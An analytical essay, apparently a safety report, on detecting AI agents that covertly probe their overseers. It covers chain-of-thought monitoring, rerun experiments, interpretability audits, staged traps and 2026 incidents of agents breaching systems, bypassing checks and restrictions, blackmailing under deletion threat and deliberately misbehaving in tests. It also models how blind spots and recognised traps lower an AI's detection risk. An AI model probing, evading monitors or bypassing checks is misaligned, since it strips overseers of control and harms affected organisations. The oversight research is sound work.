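An agent that handled 20 payments in a session would need about 120 sessions to collect the 2,400 payments in the example. Language models don't normally remember earlier sessions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents can't retain what they learn after deployment unless developers give them a way to store, update and transfer it. One very long session might be enough. Otherwise, the AI would need a memory file that lasts between sessions, or many copies that pooled their results.

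Companies have good reasons to provide such memory. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents could learn from the feedback they received in ordinary work, without any change to the model's parameters. The stored lessons also helped other models, so an organisation could pass one agent's experience to the rest. Banning memory would make it harder for an AI to study its overseers, but a company's agents would also keep repeating their mistakes.

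An agent may also create its own memory. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes an agent that, without being told to, wrote a tool for saving what it had learned and used it in later sessions. The tool stored each entry with a timestamp in an ordinary file. So an overseer can't assume that an agent has no memory just because nobody gave it one, but she can look for files like this.

The agents in the Hugging Face case used their message board partly as a memory. The agent that started the board posted its findings when its computing budget was running short, so that a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget could use them. Some agents also saved their notes there because a restart could return them to an earlier state and erase what they had learned since. To study when restarts happened, the agents set up programs that reported to the board automatically. This required no attack on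 anything, but it left a record for investigators, and METR counted 1,547 of these reports.

An overseer can read notes like these fairly easily. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) suggests that because such agents store their lessons as text, people could monitor what they learn and intervene. It also reports cases resembling reward hacking as the agents learned. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* warns that developers can't correct bad lessons without a record of where each one came from. An overseer could use the same record to find every session that contributed to a suspicious note.

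But many of the notes would also be useful for honest work. A note that the accounts department will query any payment without a receipt would help any agent that pays suppliers. A list of the weeks when the accountants ask fewer questions would be harder to explain, though an honest agent might keep one to get urgent invoices paid faster.

Training could carry some lessons from one session to the next without notes, as it did with the OpenAI research model's habit of using message boards. The overseer would then have no file to read. But training mainly strengthens behaviour that earns rewards, so an AI couldn't count on it to preserve an observation about the accountants if that observation didn't affect its score.

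## Evidence of intent behind an innocent-looking act

An agent that combines two $150 invoices to save a bank fee leaves the same record as one that combines them to see whether anyone questions a $300 payment. The two acts differ only in purpose, and a language model may not have purposes in the way a person does. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate AI misconduct, avoids this problem by treating a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. On that view, the agent is probing if it would combine fewer invoices when it had no way to learn from the accountants' response.

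An act's seriousness is a poor guide to the intent behind it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted, and on what it did to avoid detection. The combined payment would score close to zero on both, because the agent had permission to make it and hid nothing. An overseer would have to look for evidence of intent in the model's written reasoning, in repeated runs of the same situation, in the model's internals, or in its response to an opportunity the overseer has staged.

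### The model's written reasoning

The chain of thought is the easiest of these to collect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their experiments openly in it, but a model with more to hide might not. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitors could still catch a good deal of misconduct there, because some reasoning has to appear in the text. In a standard language model, information passes through the layers in one direction, so a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down and then reads it. A long enough series of reasoning steps must therefore go through the chain of thought. Models also tend to think out loud when they don't need to, but Korbak and colleagues consider this habit less reliable, since a model could lose it in training or override it.

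A single probe needs very little reasoning. An agent can combine two invoices without writing down why. Comparing the accountants' responses to hundreds of payments and deciding what they mean for a later plan would take much more reasoning. A monitor therefore has a better chance of finding the agent's purpose when the agent interprets the results than when it acts.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can use the chain of thought to determine if a model is taking dangerous actions. This differs from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. A chain of thought can leave out many steps and still be monitorable, as long as it includes the incriminating ones.

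Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is probing. Suppose also that a probing agent reveals its purpose in its reasoning 80% of the time, and that the monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent cases. Incriminating reasoning then raises the chance of probing to 81%, and clean reasoning lowers it to about 1%. If a probing agent reveals its purpose only 30% of the time, incriminating reasoning still raises the chance to 61%, but clean reasoning lowers it only to 3.6%. Lower monitorability therefore mainly weakens the overseer's ability to clear an innocent agent.

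OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there, and it could sometimes evade monitors when OpenAI pushed it to. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden codes in the text, and stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. However, *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the system card (OpenAI's report on its tests of the model), where OpenAI acknowledges that its standard evaluations also show a decline. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper, which called this kind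 of monitoring fragile.

OpenAI also reports better behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. But to the extent that the monitor relied on the model's reasoning, the flags could also have halved because Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor detected half as much of it. The flags alone can't establish that the behaviour improved, though OpenAI's other tests suggest that it did.

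Korbak and colleagues described several ways monitorability could decline. If training rewards only correct answers, the written reasoning may drift away from ordinary language. If training also rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to hide reasoning that doesn't. Kovařík and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that, after training penalised it for deceptive reasoning, concealed the signs and kept misbehaving. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another cause, rewards that don't match what the developer wants.

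New model designs could also let a model reason more without writing its reasoning down. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before producing the next word. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

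The argument that hard tasks force a model to reveal its reasoning has also weakened. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that monitoring failed on difficult prediction tasks even when the model needed its chain of thought to reach the answer. A model may have to write down some of its reasoning but still leave out the part a monitor is checking for. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five successive conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each. If several indicators worsen at once, the earliest failed condition in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed.

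### Running the same situation again

Even when a chain of thought doesn't settle the question, it can suggest explanations to test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which Anthropic put fake defamatory content about itself into the search results of its model Claude Opus 4.5. The model made up different results, and appeared to be deceiving its user to protect its developer. A closer look showed that it had mistaken the fake content for an outsider's attempt to manipulate it, which it had been trained to ignore. An investigator whose only tool answered yes-or-no questions about the model might never have thought to ask whether it suspected manipulation.

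*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the essay, turns this into a method. Investigators read the model's chain of thought for possible explanations of its behavior, then change the situation to see which explanation correctly predicts what the model does. They can't do this with a human suspect, who would remember the earlier trials, but they can restart a model from the same point thousands of times.

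On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for outside researchers to study AI agents in a similar way after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The researchers would put the same models in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would ask whether the agents tried to deceive people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also search the training data for earlier cases, and might remove parts of that data to see how the model's behaviour changed. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

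Suppose investigators want to know why an agent combines invoices. They restore the files and messages it had at the time and run the same model 200 times. Then they change one thing, run the model another 200 times, and repeat this with other changes. The results below are invented.

| What the investigators change | Runs in which the agent combines the invoices |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 of 200 (60%) |
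| The supplier's name | 118 of 200 (59%) |
| The accountants' questions go to somebody else, and the agent never sees them | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| The agent sees the questions, but a new team with new rules takes over tomorrow | 82 of 200 (41%) |

Changing the supplier's name makes almost no difference. Hiding the questions lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, about four times the standard error of the difference, so the drop is very unlikely to be chance. But an honest agent might also combine fewer invoices if it couldn't answer questions about them. In the last version, the agent can still answer the questions, but what it learns from them will be useless the next day, and the rate still falls. So in some runs, the agent apparently combines invoices to learn something it can use later.

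That purpose could still be innocent, because an agent that wanted to save the accountants from needless questions in future would produce the same table. To rule this out, the investigators would need more versions, such as one in which the lesson would help only with payments the agent isn't allowed to make.

Two hundred runs are enough here because the agent combines invoices often. If it probed in only one run in 1,000, the investigators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would need roughly 47,000 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that a change had halved the rate. Repeated runs are therefore much more useful for explaining a common habit than a rare probe.

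Investigations of real models have often found less alarming explanations than the behaviour first suggested. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion in a test. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of this kind. The cases were chosen to show that benign explanations are common, so an overseer can't use them to estimate how often suspicion is justified.

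The essay's most detailed example is about Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. A user asked it to add an automatic check to some code and then save its changes. The check found many old errors and blocked the model from saving until it fixed them. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check, against its instructions, and its reasoning included remarks about how much work it would be to fix the errors.

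Kimi cheated less when there were fewer errors, as expected if it wanted to avoid work. When asked about the situation in the third person, it never said that the errors didn't need fixing, as it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also let it choose how broadly somebody would review its work. It didn't choose a narrow review more often after cheating, so they found no substantial evidence that it was trying to cover anything up. They concluded that the model was lazy, but warned that it might have found the review test confusing or recognised it as a test.

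Investigators can't always recreate the original situation. Doing so requires the transcript and a copy of the agent's files, and a bank or website that the agent contacted may have changed since. The essay suggests using another language model to simulate the missing replies, though this could introduce differences that affect the agent. If an agent has erased part of the record, investigators may not know what to recreate. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security systems, because AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misconduct.

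Developers also have to allow the experiments. OpenAI's limits on the Hugging Face investigation excluded much of what METR had proposed in July, including the question of where the behaviour came from.

### Looking inside the model

Carlsmith recommends looking for evidence that doesn't depend on behaviour, because a schemer would try to behave well whenever it thought people were testing it. Some of that evidence is in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

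In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective planted in a model. They had trained the model to give whatever answers it believed a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) would rate highly, including answers that exploited the program's flaws. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and search its training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

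A developer has the kind of access that the three successful teams had, while a customer usually has no more than the fourth team had. But one team's failure doesn't prove that limited access was the cause. The training data also contained documents about the flaws for the teams to find, whereas an objective that arose by accident might leave none. Even if auditors found that an agent had the objective of avoiding oversight, they would still have to connect a particular payment to it.

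Newer tools use one language model to describe another model's activations in words. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports an experiment on models with a planted quirk about either Italian food or submarines. Researchers built one tool from a model with the food quirk, one from a model with the submarine quirk, and one from a model with neither. The table gives the tools' approximate detection accuracy when they worked from differences between activations.

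| Model the tool was built from | Accuracy on food models | Accuracy on submarine models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither quirk | 65% | 70% |
| Food quirk | 19% | 70% |
| Submarine quirk | 57% | 3% |

Each tool mostly missed the quirk it shared with the model under audit. A developer would naturally build such a tool from one of its own models, and the audit could then miss a hidden habit that both models had picked up in training. A tool built from another company's model would be more independent, but the developer would have to be willing to give it access to the audited model's activations.

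Kovařík and colleagues warn that an advanced AI might also adapt to tools that read its internal workings. They think this may be harder than adapting to an ordinary test.

### Staged chances to misbehave

An overseer can also set up a situation in which a prober and an honest agent are likely to act differently. Suppose she leaves a note where the agent that pays invoices will read it, stating that nobody reviews payments on Thursdays. An honest agent has little reason to move a payment to Thursday. If an honest agent would move it 5% of the time and a prober 50% of the time, the move has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of probing. Without the note, she could infer almost nothing from the day of the payment.

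These are Carlsmith's traps, and they make every probe riskier. Suppose overseers stage one in every 50 apparent gaps and catch any agent that uses a staged one. An agent that tries 30 gaps has about a 45% chance of getting caught. If it can recognise and avoid 90% of the staged ones, its risk drops to about 6%. The overseers would then have to stage about one gap in six to restore the original risk.

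Models seem to recognise many tests, but asking them isn't enough to establish this, because the question itself suggests a test. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instead built a simple classifier that reads the activations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. (Researchers call this a linear probe, but it is unrelated to strategic probing.) On a standard dataset, it ranked a test prompt above a prompt from real use about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When applied to four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception, it classed 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as test-like. The prompts in the 37% set were shorter and described more realistic situations. These results show that the model's activations contain information that distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't establish that the model acts on it.

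METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that AI systems typically know when people are testing them, and can and do choose to behave better. METR was considering highly realistic simulations as a solution but wasn't sure they were feasible.

Models may also recognise tests more often as they are trained. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that during one OpenAI training run, the share of cases where the model's reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This measure counts only what the model wrote, so it would miss cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it. The rise also doesn't show that the model got better at telling tests from real work. If the model suspected tests during real work too, it would have a reason to behave well there.

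Models that recognise a test don't always behave better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes Gemini models that worked out which kind of misconduct a test was designed to detect and then deliberately committed it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test situations as puzzles or simulations without consequences. An agent that moves its payment to Thursday might likewise be playing along with what looks like a game. Investigators could rerun the situation with a more realistic note. If the agent then stopped moving payments, playing along would be the better explanation.

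Kovařík and colleagues argue that evaluators should design tests for an AI that may adjust its behaviour to pass them, unless they have compelling evidence that it can't. Suppose that, in their example of the company with 1,000 tests, a misaligned AI can't tell the tests from the 10,000 real tasks that follow, and gains nothing from obeying. Its best strategy is to misbehave about once in every 1,000 tasks. That gives it a 37% chance of passing all the tests. If it passes, it misbehaves about ten times in real use. Tests that the AI can't recognise would catch it 63% of the time, and would limit the harm when they didn't.

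Adding tests doesn't always help. Suppose real work sometimes contains a detail that no test does, such as a reply from a customer the AI can confirm is real. The AI could behave perfectly until it sees such a detail, so it would pass any number of tests. The company would have to put equally convincing details into its tests or keep such details out of the AI's real work.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider an act that serves a misaligned AI's goals but looks to the evaluator like obedience. A misaligned AI would always prefer such an act to real obedience, and no number of tests would reveal it. Combining the invoices is such an act. A planted opportunity can expose its purpose only if it gives a probing agent reason to act differently from an honest one, as the note about Thursdays does.

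Kovařík and colleagues regard it as speculation about future methods and future AIs when people expect this problem to go away, either because companies will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use or because tools that read a model's internal workings will reliably detect scheming. They would rather build the methods and find out. They also find the evidence far from conclusive for the view, held by others, that testing will eventually fail against a superintelligent AI and give people a false sense of safety.

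Carlsmith writes that even with very good tests, overseers can't safely give an AI a real chance to escape or seize power, though what it would do with that chance is what they most want to know. He suggests training one model to tell real opportunities from simulated ones and another to produce simulations that fool it, but this works only if the first model is really trying to tell them apart.

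He also proposes "honest tests," which don't involve fooling the AI. For example, overseers could offer it a secure environment with enough freedom and resources that it would do better to pursue its real goals there than to keep waiting. The AI would have to believe the offer, and it would have less reason to believe overseers who were also setting traps for it.

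## Would probing give a power-seeking AI away?

An AI that didn't believe such an offer would have to go on waiting, and it might also have to go on probing. Some people find this reassuring. They reason that an AI can't take power without first experimenting on the people who could stop it, and that those people will notice. The argument has five premises:

1. The AI needs real experiments, because it can't learn everything by reading and reasoning.
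2. Experiments that teach it something useful leave traces.
3. Somebody notices the traces and understands them.
4. This happens before the AI can use what it has learned.
5. The overseers then do enough to stop it.

The argument depends on all five premises being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

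### Whether the AI needs to experiment

In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that a superintelligence could learn far more from a little data than people can. He thought that after three frames of a video of a falling apple, it would already be considering general relativity as a hypothesis. On this view, an AI that had read most of the internet would have little left to test.

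But an apple falls according to laws that hold everywhere, while the facts an AI would most need about its overseers are local.

A better objection is that a strong enough AI wouldn't need to probe. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, an AI waits until it can win. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would get only one real try at aligning a superintelligent AI, because they wouldn't survive a failure. Their claim is about how many chances people get to experiment, so it doesn't show that the AI needs no experiments of its own, but it does assume that the AI's first serious attempt could succeed.

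Suppose an AI will try to seize power only if its chance of success is at least 95%, and thinks its overseers are equally likely to be lax or strict. If it would succeed 99% of the time against lax overseers and 60% against strict ones, its overall chance is about 80%. It has to wait until it is about 90% sure they are lax, and a probe could help it reach that confidence. A much more capable AI might succeed 99.9% of the time against lax overseers and 97% against strict ones. Its overall chance is about 98%, so it could act at once.

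It is therefore plausible that an AI near human level would need to experiment, but doubtful that one far above that level would. If abilities rose sharply from one model to the next, a developer might replace the model that needed to probe before it started, and its successor might never need to. Overseers would then see no probes from either model, just as they would see none from an honest AI.

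### Traces that nobody recognises

An AI can rarely learn from honest work how people would respond to forbidden acts, so it is fairly safe to assume that useful experiments leave traces. It is much less certain that anyone will recognise those traces.

Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that on 15 October 2026 the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI companies had reported their own agents to it. During research and testing, the agents had got into the live systems of several Indian organisations, none of which noticed. The agents used passwords and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed, some of them in public code, and read business records, including personal data.

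A system usually records a login with a valid password as an ordinary login, so the organisations may have had traces of every visit but no reason to look at them.

The AI companies found the activity when they reviewed a second set of records, which they held. So it doesn't matter if one party overlooks a trace, as long as another party with different evidence recognises it.

Targets sometimes notice probing. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for credentials to Amazon's cloud service, while related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. Whether an attack succeeds can therefore depend a lot on which company the agent approaches. A criminal could have sent the agent, so the incident doesn't show that an AI had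 a plan of its own.

### Why repetition helps less than it seems

How much repeated probing raises an AI's risk of getting caught depends on whether the chances of exposing each probe are independent. If overseers have a 20% chance of exposing each of five probes, and the chances are independent, they will expose at least one with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But the chances may not be independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the overseers have a blind spot that hides all five probes, and otherwise they expose every probe. Each probe still has a 20% chance of exposure, but the chance of exposing at least one is now also 20%.

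Real monitoring probably lies between these extremes. The middle column below assumes a 50% chance of a blind spot that hides every probe. If there is no blind spot, the overseers have a 40% chance of exposing each probe, so the overall chance that they expose a single probe is again 20%.

| Number of probes | Chance of exposing at least one if the chances are independent | If there is a 50% chance of a blind spot | If one blind spot decides everything |
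|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

In the middle column, the AI also learns from each unexposed probe that a blind spot is more likely. After five such probes, the chance that one exists has risen from 50% to about 93%, and the risk that the next probe will be exposed has fallen from 20% to about 3%. An AI whose first few probes went unexposed would therefore have good reason to continue. It can learn this only if it can tell that nobody exposed them, so silent monitoring would help here too.

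The Indian cases look like examples of such a blind spot. According to Aryan, CERT-In found that agents in separate operations had worked out and used the same exposed credential. An organisation that couldn't tell the first login from a legitimate one had little chance of recognising the next.

Overseers can make the chances of detection more independent by changing their detectors over time, as well as by combining different kinds. If they keep the logs, they can run a new detector over old sessions and may catch probes that earlier detectors missed. When the AI probes, it therefore can't be sure that a blind spot will last.

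### Whether a badly aligned AI would stumble first

Some people expect a badly aligned AI to give itself away before it can plan a careful probe. They call this the "sordid stumble" and usually credit it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, but his own claims were a little different.

In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) accepted that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested studying AIs below human level to learn when they turn on their creators. In an essay on the website of IEET, a think tank, he argued that human values are so complicated that an AI with little spare computing power would find it easier to acquire them than to fake them. He compared faking them to maintaining a web of lies, which soon gets very complicated.

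That argument assumes that people teach the AI their values fairly consistently, in real situations. It predicts that such an AI will probably turn out well, not that people would catch one that had turned out badly. Stuart Armstrong and a co-author make the prediction about bad AIs in a later post, and describe it as a formal version of Goertzel's argument. Their thesis, the sordid stumble, is that an AI without the values people want will reveal this before it becomes able to deceive them. *Treacherous Turn*, an online introduction to Bostrom's idea, says only that Goertzel's scenario is "sometimes referred to" as the sordid stumble. Goertzel concedes in the abstract of the journal version, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, that his claims are far from definitively proven.

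Goertzel drew partly on Richard Loosemore's response to a familiar story in which somebody tells an AI to maximise human happiness and it puts everyone on a drug drip. Loosemore argued that an AI that ignored so much of what it knew about people's intentions would have failed much simpler instructions long before. This is a good reason to expect early warning of an AI that acts against its own understanding of its instructions. But an AI that followed instructions only because people were watching would pass the simple tests.

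The incidents of 2026 partly support the idea that a power-seeking AI would stumble while probing. Models that couldn't reliably fool a monitor broke rules anyway, and many wrote down their reasons. But most of them revealed a willingness to cheat for a score, which a model could do while concealing a longer plan. Developers who have seen hundreds of cases of cheating may also mistake a real probe for another one.

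Goertzel's assumption about computing power also looks doubtful, because developers now give some agents a lot of computing power for reasoning. A schemer also has less to fake than he supposed, since it only has to behave well wherever people might check, not imitate human values in every respect.

A lot depends on how long AIs spend in the stage where they have something to hide but can't yet hide it. Suppose a developer produces a new model every four months. If the stage lasts a year, about three models will pass through it, and people will have several chances to notice. If it lasts two months, there is a 50% chance that no model will pass through it. Developers could also accidentally shorten the stage by punishing visible signs of bad values until models learn to hide them.

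### How long discovery took in 2026

Overseers must also recognise a probe in time. The table dates four of the year's incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the first case to April, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's later measures. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers OpenAI's September pause.

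| Case | When the agents acted | When somebody found out | When others were told | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in three organisations | From April | By 30 July, when Anthropic scanned old transcripts | 30 July | By 31 August, Anthropic had halted external hacking tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks |
| OpenAI's agent on the Australian Medicare website | 18 June | August, when OpenAI reviewed its models' conduct | 10 September (the Australian government) | OpenAI apologised, and the prime minister promised an investigation |
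| OpenAI's agent in a training run | 20 September | Within minutes, according to California's complaint | By 25 September | Staff stopped the run about two hours later, and OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models |
| Several companies' agents in Indian organisations | Before 15 October | Before 15 October, when the companies reviewed their records | 15 October (the public) | CERT-In published a warning |

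In the Australian case, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find the breach and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents had gone undisclosed for at least three months. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* notes that the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents, like those in India, hadn't detected the intrusions themselves.

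Attacks were discovered much faster when they were conspicuous or somebody was watching as they happened. Hugging Face cut off its intruders within days, and the UK institute took three days to catch its own test agents through monitoring. In the September case, OpenAI was monitoring the training run live. The speed of discovery seems to depend more on live monitoring than on how serious the breach is.

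None of the four is a known strategic probe:

- **Anthropic's three organisations.** This was an accident of test design. Anthropic had set up the security exercises wrongly, and the models reached real systems.
- **The Medicare website.** The agent went too far with an ordinary research task.
- **The Indian organisations.** The agents did more than their tasks allowed. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion article, warns that the announcement gives no basis for claiming that an AI had developed malicious intent.
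- **The September training run.** This is harder to classify. The agent got past restrictions on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. It was probably looking for help with its task, but an AI testing those restrictions could have done the same.

Most of these agents weren't trying to stay hidden for long, so an AI that was trying would probably take longer to find.

The table also leaves out every case that nobody has discovered, which makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose incidents happen at a steady rate, and people discover half of them after a week and the other half after a year. Somebody who listed the known incidents after six months would see only the first half and conclude that discovery takes a week, when the true average is about six months. Recent cases are the most misleading, because any incidents from September that take a long time to discover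 are not in the table yet.

Whether discovery comes in time also depends on how quickly the AI can use what it learns. Suppose discovery takes 60 days on average and is equally likely on any day until it happens. The chance that overseers find a probe within *t* days is then

1 − exp(−*t*/60).

The chance of discovery is about 2% over one day, 39% over 30 days and 99.8% over a year. An AI that could finish its plan the next day would almost certainly do so before it was discovered, while one that needed a year would almost certainly be discovered first. But if the developer deleted its logs after 30 days and had no other evidence, the chance would stay at 39% however long the AI waited.

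AI agents can do damage very quickly. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that a malicious package published by Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the repository removed it. Eurasia Review describes a separate campaign in which human attackers used AI against print-management software and had control of one American high school's network seven minutes after getting in. These times show that an AI could use one answer from its probing, such as which password still works, long before a monthly review. They don't show that it could complete a whole plan in an afternoon, because taking power from a developer or a government is much harder than breaking into a school.

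### Warning shots and the response

Even overseers who discover a probe in time may do too little about it. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a warning shot as a public display of misalignment that falls short of an existential catastrophe. It says that early work on AI safety often assumed there would be no useful warning shots, a view it associates especially with Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The post argues that this assumption is now weaker, partly because AI models are very good at some things and poor at others, so a model may attempt something it can't carry through. It also says that almost nobody is planning how to respond when a warning shot comes.

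A strategic probe would make a poor warning shot. *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer* proposes that a warning must be timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected to change what society does. A careful probe does no visible harm, so few people would feel anything about it. An AI that spaced its probes over months would not shock people suddenly. Each new case would also surprise people less than the one before, and by October 2026 finding an AI agent in somebody else's computer system was no longer unexpected.

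People also get used to warnings. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* compares them to the small faults that investigators find after a plane crash or an explosion at a steel plant. Each fault had done no immediate harm, and people had reasons to ignore it, so they came to treat it as normal. OpenAI's staff may have reacted similarly to the alert about their own agents in June 2026.

*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* calls a warning convincing only if it makes more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. It mentions a researcher who would change his mind if an AI took control of a data centre, and suggests that by then it would probably be too late. It adds that people could pass the point of no return without realising it.

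But the visibility argument only requires someone with the authority to restrict a model to act on the evidence, as the UK institute and OpenAI both did in 2026. It doesn't depend on persuading half of all policymakers. Stopping a test or a training run is much less disruptive than withdrawing a product from customers, so the evidence for the last premise is fairly good for small restrictions and poor for large ones.

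Small restrictions may still fail if they leave part of the problem in place. Aryan reports that in criminal campaigns CERT-In investigated, attackers returned on a larger scale to organisations that had only partly fixed their weaknesses. An AI that moved on to another permission would also know which act had led to the restriction.

Outsiders can't respond to a breach until somebody tells them about it. iAfrica says that governments depend on voluntary reports from the companies whose agents cause the breaches. Eurasia Review argues that such a report should include evidence of what the agent reached and how its access ended. After a possible probe, the organisation would also need to know what the agent could have learned. If the agent had discovered that nobody checks payments below $300, the organisation could start checking some of them at random. That would make the discovery much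 less useful, and the organisation wouldn't first have to prove why the agent wanted it.
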